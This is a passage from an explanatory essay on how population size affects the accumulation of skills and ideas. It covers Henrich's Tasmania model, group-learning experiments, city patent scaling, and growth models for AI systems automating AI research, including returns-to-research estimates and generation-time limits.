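| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

(The changes are in units of β_H.) If a group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, but more slowly, while a skill with a ratio of 8 starts to decay. It decays until only a simpler version remains, which people can pass on reliably. Someone may reinvent the full version, but it will decay again.

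Population matters less here than in Kremer's model, where twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. In Henrich's equation, doubling the group always adds 0.69β_H to the gain in skill per generation. At a ratio of 7, going from 1,000 to 2,000 learners more than doubles the pace of improvement, but going from one million to two million raises it by only 9 per cent. If the group stays the same size, skill rises by the same amount in every generation. The equation therefore explains stagnation or decline in small groups better than acceleration in large ones. It also doesn't specify how much a unit of skill adds to output. If each unit raised output by a fixed percentage, steady gains in skill would produce exponential growth in output.

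### The Tasmanian toolkit

Henrich wrote the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few tools after some 10,000 years of isolation from Australia. They had about 24, while Australians across the strait had almost all of these plus hundreds of more specialised tools. About 4,000 people lived on Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich counts 800 to 1,000 of them as learners, leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given skill.

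The archaeological record shows some of the decline. At Rocky Cape, people left one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period, which fits the prediction that simple skills can improve while harder ones decay.

Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians sensibly gave up what they did not need in a cool maritime climate. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, whose climate was similar or harsher. The Fuegians hunted and fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven different tools. They had also kept in touch with larger populations to the north.

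Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. For most of the other missing items, nobody knows whether Tasmanians ever had them. Bone points were also easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. After abandoning them, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and learned many songs and dances. If copying errors had destroyed the hardest skills first, bone points should have outlasted several of these.

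Henrich suspects that the bone tools went together with fitted winter clothing, which takes more skill to make. That would answer the objection, but the evidence for the clothing is indirect. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women usually had to pull while swimming alongside. Tasmania illustrates the model well but is a poor test of it, because only one loss is well documented.

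### Comparing many societies

Pacific islands make a better test, because the sea limits how much their inhabitants can learn from neighbours. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing gear of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools and the working parts of each tool. In a column on the study, the science writer Matt Ridley writes that a stick for prying clams off a reef had one part and a baited crab trap had 16. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times the population but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tools.

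In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard and colleagues found a similar link among 40 small-scale farming and herding societies. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of tool parts.

Among eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, Vaesen and colleagues count only these two as finding an effect of population. In four of the other six, only environmental risk was linked to complexity, perhaps because people who may starve if a hunt fails put more work into their weapons. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt the two positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who get more practice, so tools could become more complex even if copying errors hardly mattered.

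Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, object that this tally counts much the same data three times and includes a study that tested nothing. Their main complaint is that the negative studies used census figures, whereas N in the model is the number of people who can learn from one another. Hunter-gatherers on a continent learn from neighbouring groups, so a band of 200 may draw on the skills of thousands.

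This is a fair point about the model, but it could also be used to explain away almost any negative result. A test would have to measure contact between groups independently, and few studies have done so. According to *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, population size may predict the number of tools better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. This could be because census figures are more accurate for food producers, or because specialisation matters more among them.

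### Whom people copy

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone finds and copies the most skilled person. In simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears if people copy the majority or learn only from their parents. If they copy at random, the link holds only for some population sizes. Several field studies report that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents.

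Henrich and colleagues answer that people start by learning from their parents and switch later if they meet someone clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but according to the same study, boys learned elephant hunting from great hunters. In a larger population, a learner is more likely to meet someone worth switching to.

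Henrich's original paper already covered learning from parents. If learners copy the most skilled person a fraction p of the time and a parent otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by p. Skill then changes more slowly, but the minimum group size needed to sustain it stays the same.

I find this reply less reassuring than Henrich does. When p is zero, the equation gives no change in average skill, which implies that children copy their parents with no average loss. If they instead lose as much as they would in copying anyone else, then with p at one half and α/β_H at 7, the smallest sustainable group grows from 616 learners to about 380,000. This estimate ignores the wider spread of skill that would build up between families, which would lower the number. Population size would still matter, but hardly any ancient society would have been large enough to keep such a skill.

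Henrich and colleagues cite a study by Bell that measured the skill of women in Tonga who were learning a new weaving technique. Their skill roughly followed a Gumbel curve. Bell's estimates of α and β_H suggested that the technique could plausibly decay if the instructors were not skilled enough. Weavers in Tonga had lost the technique after European contact and had to reconstruct it from a tattered museum piece.

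### Groups of two to sixteen

Experimenters can control who learns from whom. Derex and colleagues recruited 366 male students in 2013 for a computer game described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched demonstrations of how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net, then played 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Nets earned more points but were harder to draw. After each round, players could see how the rest of their group had done and study one other player's design.

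Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* (2013) reports that larger groups developed more effective designs and were less likely to stop drawing nets altogether. By the last round, this had happened in 8 of the 15 pairs, 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse relative to their size. Derex and colleagues replied in *Derex et al. reply* (2014) that individuals in larger groups were slightly more likely to draw nets, though the difference was not statistically significant. They estimated that a player on their own would have a 20 per cent chance of still drawing nets in the last round. At that rate, nobody would draw nets in 64 per cent of pairs, compared with only 3 per cent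 of groups of sixteen.

The actual results are close to these figures, so the larger groups may have kept the net simply because they had more people who might remember it. That still helps a group keep what it knows, because one person who knows a technique can teach it to the rest, but it doesn't show that members of large groups learn better.

Having more people to learn from can even hinder improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay and colleagues had people make paper planes after seeing planes made by one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw two or four had better planes available to them, yet flight distance improved over the generations only among those who saw one, and no more than among people who worked alone. Fay and colleagues suspect that seeing several planes overloaded people's working memory, which would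 mean that a larger group helps only if learners can take in the extra information.

### When everyone sees everything

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd tested whether members of a group can have too much contact with each other. They had 144 students play a game about curing a virus. Each player started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time. Two of the 56 possible mixtures produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and B1 to B2 and then B3. To get further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

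The students played 72 rounds in groups of six. In half of the groups, all six saw one another's results throughout. In the other half, the six worked in three pairs. After round 36, players in these groups took turns visiting another pair for three rounds.

| Groups of six | Found A3 | Found B3 | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Partly connected | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

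The fully connected groups did better at first. In almost 70 per cent of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two rounds of its discovery, so the whole group was soon on the same path. No one then had a reason to start on the other path, because its first steps would score less. On average, these groups stopped improving after 35 rounds. Separate pairs often took different paths, and the visits then brought A3 and B3 together.

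Separation did not always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs had taken the same path. In the other two, the pairs had taken different paths, but after the visits everyone switched to the path with the higher score.

The game favours diversity because the best remedies require ingredients from both paths. Copying was also effortless in the game, whereas a pair of real toolmakers working alone might forget half of what they knew. Derex and Boyd mention an experiment by Mason and Watts in which players could reach any solution in a single move, and more connected groups did better. So contact helps when people only have to find and spread one good solution, while separation helps when progress requires parts that look unpromising until someone combines them. Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate level of contact to work best outside the laboratory,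 because it limits the loss of skills but leaves room for different approaches. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) also conclude in *Divide and conquer* that intermediate fragmentation is best.

### Biases that everyone shares

Separate groups help only if they try different things. In *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, Thompson and Griffiths (2021) studied what happens when people have the same preconceptions. They arranged 1,250 participants in chains of ten. Each person saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds, redrew it from memory, tried out four variations and passed on a final design. The score depended only on the arrowhead's width and length, and designs closer to the best one always scored higher, so a chain that kept making small improvements should have reached the best design.

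In 25 of the 125 chains, participants only redrew the arrowhead, without any scores. Their drawings drifted towards a favourite shape of medium size. The other 100 chains were split equally among four versions of the task, with the best arrowhead at different distances from this favourite. Average scores fell as that distance grew, from 950 out of 1,000 in the closest version to 934, 883 and finally 856 in the furthest.

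Thompson and Griffiths explain this with a model in which memory pulls each copy towards the favourite, while experiments push it towards the best design. Suppose each person's memory closes 20 per cent of the gap to the favourite and their experiments close 10 per cent of the gap to the best. The chain then settles a third of the way from the favourite to the best, where the two forces cancel. The real chains stopped at about that point. Scores did not rise significantly after the third generation, so longer chains would probably not have helped.

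The participants did learn something, since they scored higher than those who had only redrawn the arrowhead. But each person learned from only one other, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people could compare several designs and choose the best. Comparing designs might correct the bias, or strengthen it if everyone found the same wrong design appealing. A shared preference of this kind is a particular worry for copies of a single AI model.

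### Patents in large cities

Most of this evidence comes from small groups, but Henrich and colleagues also cite research on cities. In *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that the number of new patents in American metropolitan areas rises with population to the power of about 1.27. A city twice as large as another therefore produces about 2.4 times as many patents, or 21 per cent more per resident.

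Bettencourt and colleagues also modelled a city that grows by using the resources its residents produce. If these resources increase faster than population, growth is hyperbolic, and the city runs into trouble as it approaches the finite-time singularity. It can avoid this through a major innovation that resets the conditions for growth, but the larger the city has become, the less time it has before it needs the next one. With the exponent for total wages, about 1.12, doubling the population would cut this time by 8 per cent. The patent exponent of 1.27 would give a cut of 17 per cent, but wages are a closer measure of a city's resources.

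The model shows how fast innovations would have to arrive, but gives no reason to expect them to arrive that fast. Comparing cities in one year doesn't show what happens to a single city as it grows. Large cities also attract inventors who trained elsewhere, which raises their patent counts without making anyone more inventive.

The exponent also depends on where a city's boundary is drawn. Suppose a city has a million residents and 1,000 patents a year, and its commuter towns have another 500,000 residents and 100 patents. Including the towns lowers the number of patents per thousand residents from 1 to 0.73. For *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws* (2015), Elsa Arcaute and colleagues drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of different ways. Most of the quantities they studied rose in proportion to population. For the others, the exponent varied considerably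 with the boundaries. Large cities may well be more inventive per person, but the exponent of 1.27 is not a fixed value.

### What accumulation requires

Population size is only one influence on whether a group builds up knowledge. The models and experiments point to five requirements:

- **Faithful transmission:** learners must keep most of what they copy.
- **Retention:** enough people, or a lasting record, must preserve each technique.
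- **Selection:** learners must be able to recognise a better version and adopt it.
- **Variety:** some people must keep trying approaches that score worse at first.
- **The right amount of contact:** good solutions must spread, but slowly enough for alternatives to develop.

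## When the innovators are software

A weaver needs long practice to master a difficult technique, and everyone she teaches has to start from the beginning. A trained AI model is a file that an engineer can copy quickly, and each copy has every skill of the original. Romer's distinction between designs and skills does not hold for AI models, because their skills are part of the design.

Copying software researchers could restart the loop between people and ideas, which weakened when richer families stopped having more children. A company that wants more of these researchers can rent more computers and run more copies, without waiting for births or schooling. If the copies' discoveries earn money or save computing power, the company can run even more.

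This idea is older than today's language models. Since the 1990s, Robin Hanson has written about emulated minds, which are scans of human brains that run on computers. In Hanson's scenario, employers copy their best workers until an extra copy earns barely more than it costs to run, much as Malthus's farmers multiplied until they were back at subsistence. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used a simpler thought experiment called the Duplicator, a machine that instantly copies a person along with their knowledge. More resources could then lead to more people again, and Karnofsky expected economic growth to explode. Both arguments apply even if the copied minds are no better than human ones, as long as they are cheap to multiply.

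### A population that lives on computers

Computing power limits the number of copies, much as land limited the number of farmers. The limit is high because training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that the computers that trained a leading system at the time could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Eth and Davidson expect the number to reach many millions within a few years.

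A copy may not do as much research as a human in the same time, though. The first systems able to do all AI research might have to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

Copying by itself also brings only a one-time gain. If the duplication parameter λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 63 times as fast. But if their number then stays the same and ideas keep getting harder to find, growth fades, as it does in any population of constant size. For growth to accelerate, the copies' discoveries have to make it possible to run more copies.

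### More copies from the same computers

A toy model in Forethought's study shows how this could happen. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. The pace after that depends on how much harder the next doubling is.

If the second doubling of efficiency takes three papers, two researchers finish them in a month and a half. If every further doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings keep getting faster, and infinitely many fit into eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the third then takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The dividing line between the two cases is a doubling in the number of papers each time,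 because the number of researchers also doubles.

Ord derives the general case from Jones's equation. The amount of AI labour is

L = CA

where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power provides. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^r, with

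r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, even if the number of computers stays fixed. Improving the software adds researchers, which raises the growth rate by an amount that depends on λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which lowers the growth rate by an amount that depends on β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and balancing model size against the amount of training data.

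Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.1, and efficiency initially grows at 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The singularity is then 1/(0.1 × 1) = 10 years away. If λ is 0.4 and β is still 0.5, r is 0.9 and the growth rate declines over time.

| Years | Efficiency with λ = 0.6 | Efficiency with λ = 0.5 | Efficiency with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
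| 5 | 1,024 | 148 | 58 |
| 9 | 10 billion | 8,100 | 613 |
| 10 | infinite | 22,000 | 1,024 |

After a year, the three cases are too close for any real measurement to distinguish. Growth in the last column is fading, but efficiency still rises a thousandfold in ten years, so a loop that fails to accelerate may still change a great deal before it slows down.

More computing power speeds up growth but doesn't change the exponent. Doubling C once, at the start, would shorten the time to the singularity in the first case from ten years to 6.6. In the fading case, growth would start 32 per cent faster but still fade.

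The human loop was stronger in one respect. In Kremer's model, with land's share at one third, doubling technology makes room for eight times as many people, while doubling the efficiency of software only doubles the number of copies. Growth could therefore accelerate in a population of farmers as long as β was less than three times λ, but in a population of software researchers β must be less than λ itself. Software researchers have the advantage that a new copy can start work at once, and the difficulty of finding new ideas may also rise more slowly in computing than elsewhere, as Jones's estimate of 0.2 for chips suggests.

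### When discoveries pay for computers

Computing power doesn't have to stay constant. If better software earns money, its owner can buy more machines, which is the stage that failed in the human loop. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency also pays for 50% more computing power. The amount of research labour then triples with each doubling of efficiency, instead of doubling. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, this raises the exponent from 0.9 to 1.13, and growth reaches a singularity in about seven and a half years instead of fading.

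Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model both routes together. In their model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if feedback within software research alone does not. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

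Forethought's researchers also think the loops involving hardware are more likely to accelerate than the software loop. Their *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives a probability of about 50 per cent that the software loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself, 65 per cent for AI that designs better chips, and 80 per cent for AI that increases chip production. These figures are judgements, and the hardware loops would take longer to complete each cycle.

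Machines that build more machines could raise growth even without new ideas. The economists Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production, which would let machines replicate themselves without people, from automating research, which would let machines improve themselves without people. They conclude that automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate by itself, and that automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

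### Estimates of the returns ratio

For the software loop, researchers usually estimate the returns ratio, λ/β, which is easier to measure than λ and β separately. Growth accelerates if the ratio is above 1.

The quickest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 20 per cent a year while the number of researchers grows by 10 per cent, the ratio is 2. This assumes that both have grown steadily for long enough that the extra researchers just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

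Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show how misleading the shortcut can be. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. They measured efficiency by converting the program's gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the increase in computing power that would have had the same effect. They measured effort by the number of tests per day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the shortcut, which divides the first rate by the second, gives a ratio of 2.4.

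They then fitted a version of Jones's equation that allows for random shocks, including sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began evaluating positions with a neural network. This gave a ratio of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The same chess data imply strong acceleration under the first method and fading growth under the second. The second method is better, but its result isn't precise enough to rule out a ratio of 1 or slightly more.

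Erdil and colleagues had much less data for four other kinds of software. They knew roughly how fast efficiency had improved over the whole period, and they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. They combined this single observation per field with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β.

| Kind of software | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of λ/β | 90 per cent range |
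|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best allocation under constraints), 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes a ratio below 1. The estimate for logic solvers has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues combined the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a claim from the abstract of an earlier study that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware.

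Language models matter most here because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* covers them along with image recognition and reinforcement learning. Its estimates again span the threshold of 1, with a good deal of probability above it, and it describes the available measures of effort and progress as very imperfect.

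Forethought's study starts from Erdil and colleagues' figures and adjusts them. Better training methods multiply the benefits of other improvements, such as letting a model use tools, and this effect might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency could plausibly double it again. With these adjustments, the study's best guess for the ratio is between about 1 and 4.

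The study then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year. Some of the progress credited to them may have come from larger experiments, which a population of copies on a fixed set of computers could not run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore adds a second condition for an explosion, that research labour can readily substitute for computing power. None of these adjustments is based on direct measurement, and together they matter more than the difference between a ratio just below 1 and one just above it.

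Another problem is that the image-recognition figures measure how much computing power it takes to train a system, while the number of copies in the equation depends on how much it takes to run one. The two often improve together, but a discovery that halves the computing power needed for training does not necessarily double the number of researchers that can be run.

Even with a precise ratio, researchers could not tell how soon an acceleration would become dramatic. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the singularity is ten years away. If λ is 0.06 and β is 0.05, the ratio is the same, but the singularity is a hundred years away. Distinguishing these cases requires separate values for λ and β, which are very hard to estimate when effort and technology have grown together. In the American productivity data that Bloom, Jones and their co-authors used, the correlation between effort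 and technology is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, as a result, 67 years of data provide about as much information on the separate parameters as three independent years would.

They could not even rule out that the number of American researchers had no effect on productivity. Their chess data do show a link between effort and improvement, and a link that strong would arise by chance only about 1 time in 250. But cause and effect could run the other way, if developers ran more tests whenever the program seemed ripe for improvement.

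The estimates make acceleration plausible, but not a safe assumption. They describe past discoveries made by human researchers. As software approaches the best possible performance on given hardware, the ratio has to fall towards zero. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, so a ratio above 1 today might not last until AI systems can take over the research.

### More researchers of the same quality

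In the equation L = CA, as in Kremer's model, the number of innovators grows but their intelligence stays the same. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, to distinguish it from an intelligence explosion.

Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. They would presumably choose the mix of efficiency and intelligence that worked best, so having the extra option should not leave them worse off.

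Recent history suggests the option is valuable. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did roughly the same things as GPT-3.5 at a lower cost, while GPT-4 could do things that GPT-3.5 could not. According to Forethought, developers are generally much more excited by a model that can do more than by one that does the same for less, and they tend to adopt the most powerful model they can get. A better researcher may also see immediately that an experiment is pointless, while a thousand ordinary researchers might all run it.

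But the bound holds only if the rest of the model is right, including its assumptions that the software can already do everything a human researcher does and that doubling its efficiency doubles the useful labour. If copies of the same software keep having the same ideas, λ could be much lower than among people. The equation also leaves out the time and computing power that experiments take. A more realistic model could therefore give slower growth than the labour explosion, even if the software becomes more intelligent.

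Ord warns against reading too much into the efficiency measure. AI systems have gained many of their recent abilities from tasks where a computer can check the answer. Present methods might fail on tasks whose results nobody can reliably score, even with unlimited computing power. Efficiency in the model could then go to infinity while the software remained worse than people at some kinds of work.

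### Tasks that only people can do

Software may be able to do some of the many tasks in a research project long before it can do the rest. In a 2017 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, the tasks that remain for people can hold back the whole economy, however productive the machines become.

Suppose a team of 100 people has ten equally large tasks, all of them essential. Software takes over five and does them instantly at no cost. The 100 people can now concentrate on the other five, so the team gets twice as much done. Running a million times as many copies of the software would not increase output further, because the people are still the slowest part.

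The ceiling is higher if more work on one task can partly make up for less on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 if the tasks have to come in fixed proportions. If people have to do a share h of the tasks, and σ is below 1, automation can multiply research effort by at most

1/h^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks that only people can do | Largest gain if σ = 0 | Largest gain if σ = 0.5 |
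|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 per cent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1 per cent | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| none | no ceiling | no ceiling |

These are gains in effort, and the gain in speed is smaller if λ is below 1. If λ is 0.6, ten times the effort makes progress four times as fast.

If the share of tasks left to humans stopped falling at 10 per cent, the research team would in effect stay the same size and growth would eventually fade. If people automated a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the maximum research effort would rise exponentially, and technology would eventually grow exponentially too. For growth to accelerate, the remaining share must shrink faster as the technology improves, or disappear.

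*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines this ceiling with the labour explosion. Each improvement in the technology can raise the supply of AI labour and reduce the share of tasks that need people. In the long run, the slower of these two processes limits how fast research effort can grow. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, doubling the number of copies with each doubling of efficiency produces acceleration only if the human share also falls fast enough. That share has to fall by about 44 per cent per doubling of efficiency if σ is 0, or by 25 per cent if σ is 0.5.

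Consistent with this, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. But making a model cheaper to run does not by itself advance automation. If a model cannot identify which research questions are worth asking, halving its running cost will not change that. The human share falls only when software gains new abilities. The estimates of the returns ratio mostly measure efficiency, so they provide little information about how fast that happens.

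## How fast the loop can turn

In the equations for software researchers, every small gain in efficiency adds researchers at once. In practice, developers must find an improvement, train a model that includes it and test the result before the new model can help find the next improvement. The length of each such round is the generation time, which for people is about 25 years. Ord argues that growth from such a loop can reach a singularity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvements are.

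### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord first considers smooth growth, without rounds. If A grows at the rate f(A), gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Suppose A grows at a rate f(A) that stays above zero. The time A takes to become infinite is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting value to infinity, and growth reaches a singularity if that time is finite. For f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the integral is infinite, so A never reaches a singularity.

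Some growth is faster than exponential and still never becomes infinite. Ord's main example is the equation behind Kurzweil's double exponential:

dA/dt = A log A

If A starts at 2, time is in years and the logarithm is natural, A reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. A eventually overtakes any exponential, but it stays finite at every date. Going from 2 to 4 takes 0.69 years, from 4 to 8 takes 0.41 and from 8 to 16 takes 0.29, and the nth doubling takes about 1/n years when n is large. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

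A population of A AI researchers could grow at a rate proportional to A log A if each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Ord finds this plausible, but duplication or depletion could easily slow growth further. A slightly stronger effect would bring the singularity back, since a growth rate proportional to A(log A)^1.01 is enough to produce one. If growth is smooth, the range between exponential growth and a singularity is therefore very narrow.

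### Growth in rounds

Rounds make the zone much wider. If every round takes six months, only ten fit into five years. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite after five years, or after any other period. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

The table shows three projects that start at level 1. In one, every round takes six months, and each improvement is twice as large as the last. In the other two, every round adds 1. Their first round takes six months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, except that in the last column no round can be shorter than a week.

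| Months | Fixed rounds, doubling improvements | Halving rounds, equal improvements | Halving rounds with a one-week minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | infinite | 7 |
| 24 | 16 | – | 59 |
| 48 | 256 | – | 163 |
| 60 | 1,024 | – | 215 |

The twentieth improvement would take about 30 seconds if there were no minimum. The minimum makes growth linear after the first year, and by the fourth year the project with six-month rounds has overtaken this one.

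Even enormous improvements per round cannot produce a singularity unless the rounds get shorter. Suppose A starts at 2 and each six-month round adds A². A then grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, and reaches about 11 trillion after two and a half years. In the smooth equation with the same numbers, A becomes infinite after three months. The doubling time also shrinks towards zero in the version with rounds, but the generation time stays at six months, so there is no singularity.

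Ord reduces unlimited improvement in a finite time to two conditions. Infinitely many rounds of improvement have to fit into that time, and the improvements have to add up to more than any limit. Rounds that halve in length each time meet the first condition, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on don't shrink fast enough. The improvements can get smaller each round, as long as their total still grows without limit.

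In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems doing the work behind Moore's law. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, these AI researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, reaching the singularity after four years. This works only if everything else speeds up too, including the factories.

Progress could still be drastic without a singularity. Nobody expects A to become infinite anyway, and a roughly five-trillion-fold improvement in two and a half years would be an enormous change. Ord similarly argues that if AI gave research a constant tenfold speed-up, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace.

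### What sets the generation time

Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds to decades. A model can redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the finest circuits on today's chips, could take decades. Chips also spend months in the factory, and a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build. Experiments take time to run, and a company has to test a new model before relying on it.

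The short loops cannot replace the long ones. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold may improve for a while, but the model inside stays the same, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. There are few public figures for the loops that matter more. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

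If the generation time has a minimum, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once it reaches the minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, provided that each generation still improves A by the same percentage. Growth eventually levels off as A approaches a ceiling, which could come from the hardware, the algorithms or a lack of training data.

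During the accelerating phase, A might grow by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after. If that pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite, even though the growth looks hyperbolic. Measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on what happens at levels of A that nobody has reached.

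At least one company has recently sped up its AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of research at Anthropic in 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

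The finding is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubled pace also doesn't establish the generation time, since it could come from shorter rounds or larger improvements in each round.

### Inputs that nobody can copy

Suppose a round takes ten months, of which nine are research that software can speed up and one is a training run that it cannot. If the research goes ten times as fast, the round takes 1.9 months, which is about five times as fast overall. If the research goes a hundred times as fast, the round takes 1.09 months. Even with instant research, the training run sets a minimum generation time of one month, so the loop can speed up at most tenfold.

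*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) names several inputs that could hold the loop back in this way: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. Computing power for experiments is the most disputed. More copies of a model can propose more ideas, but testing them requires computers, which cannot run everything at once.

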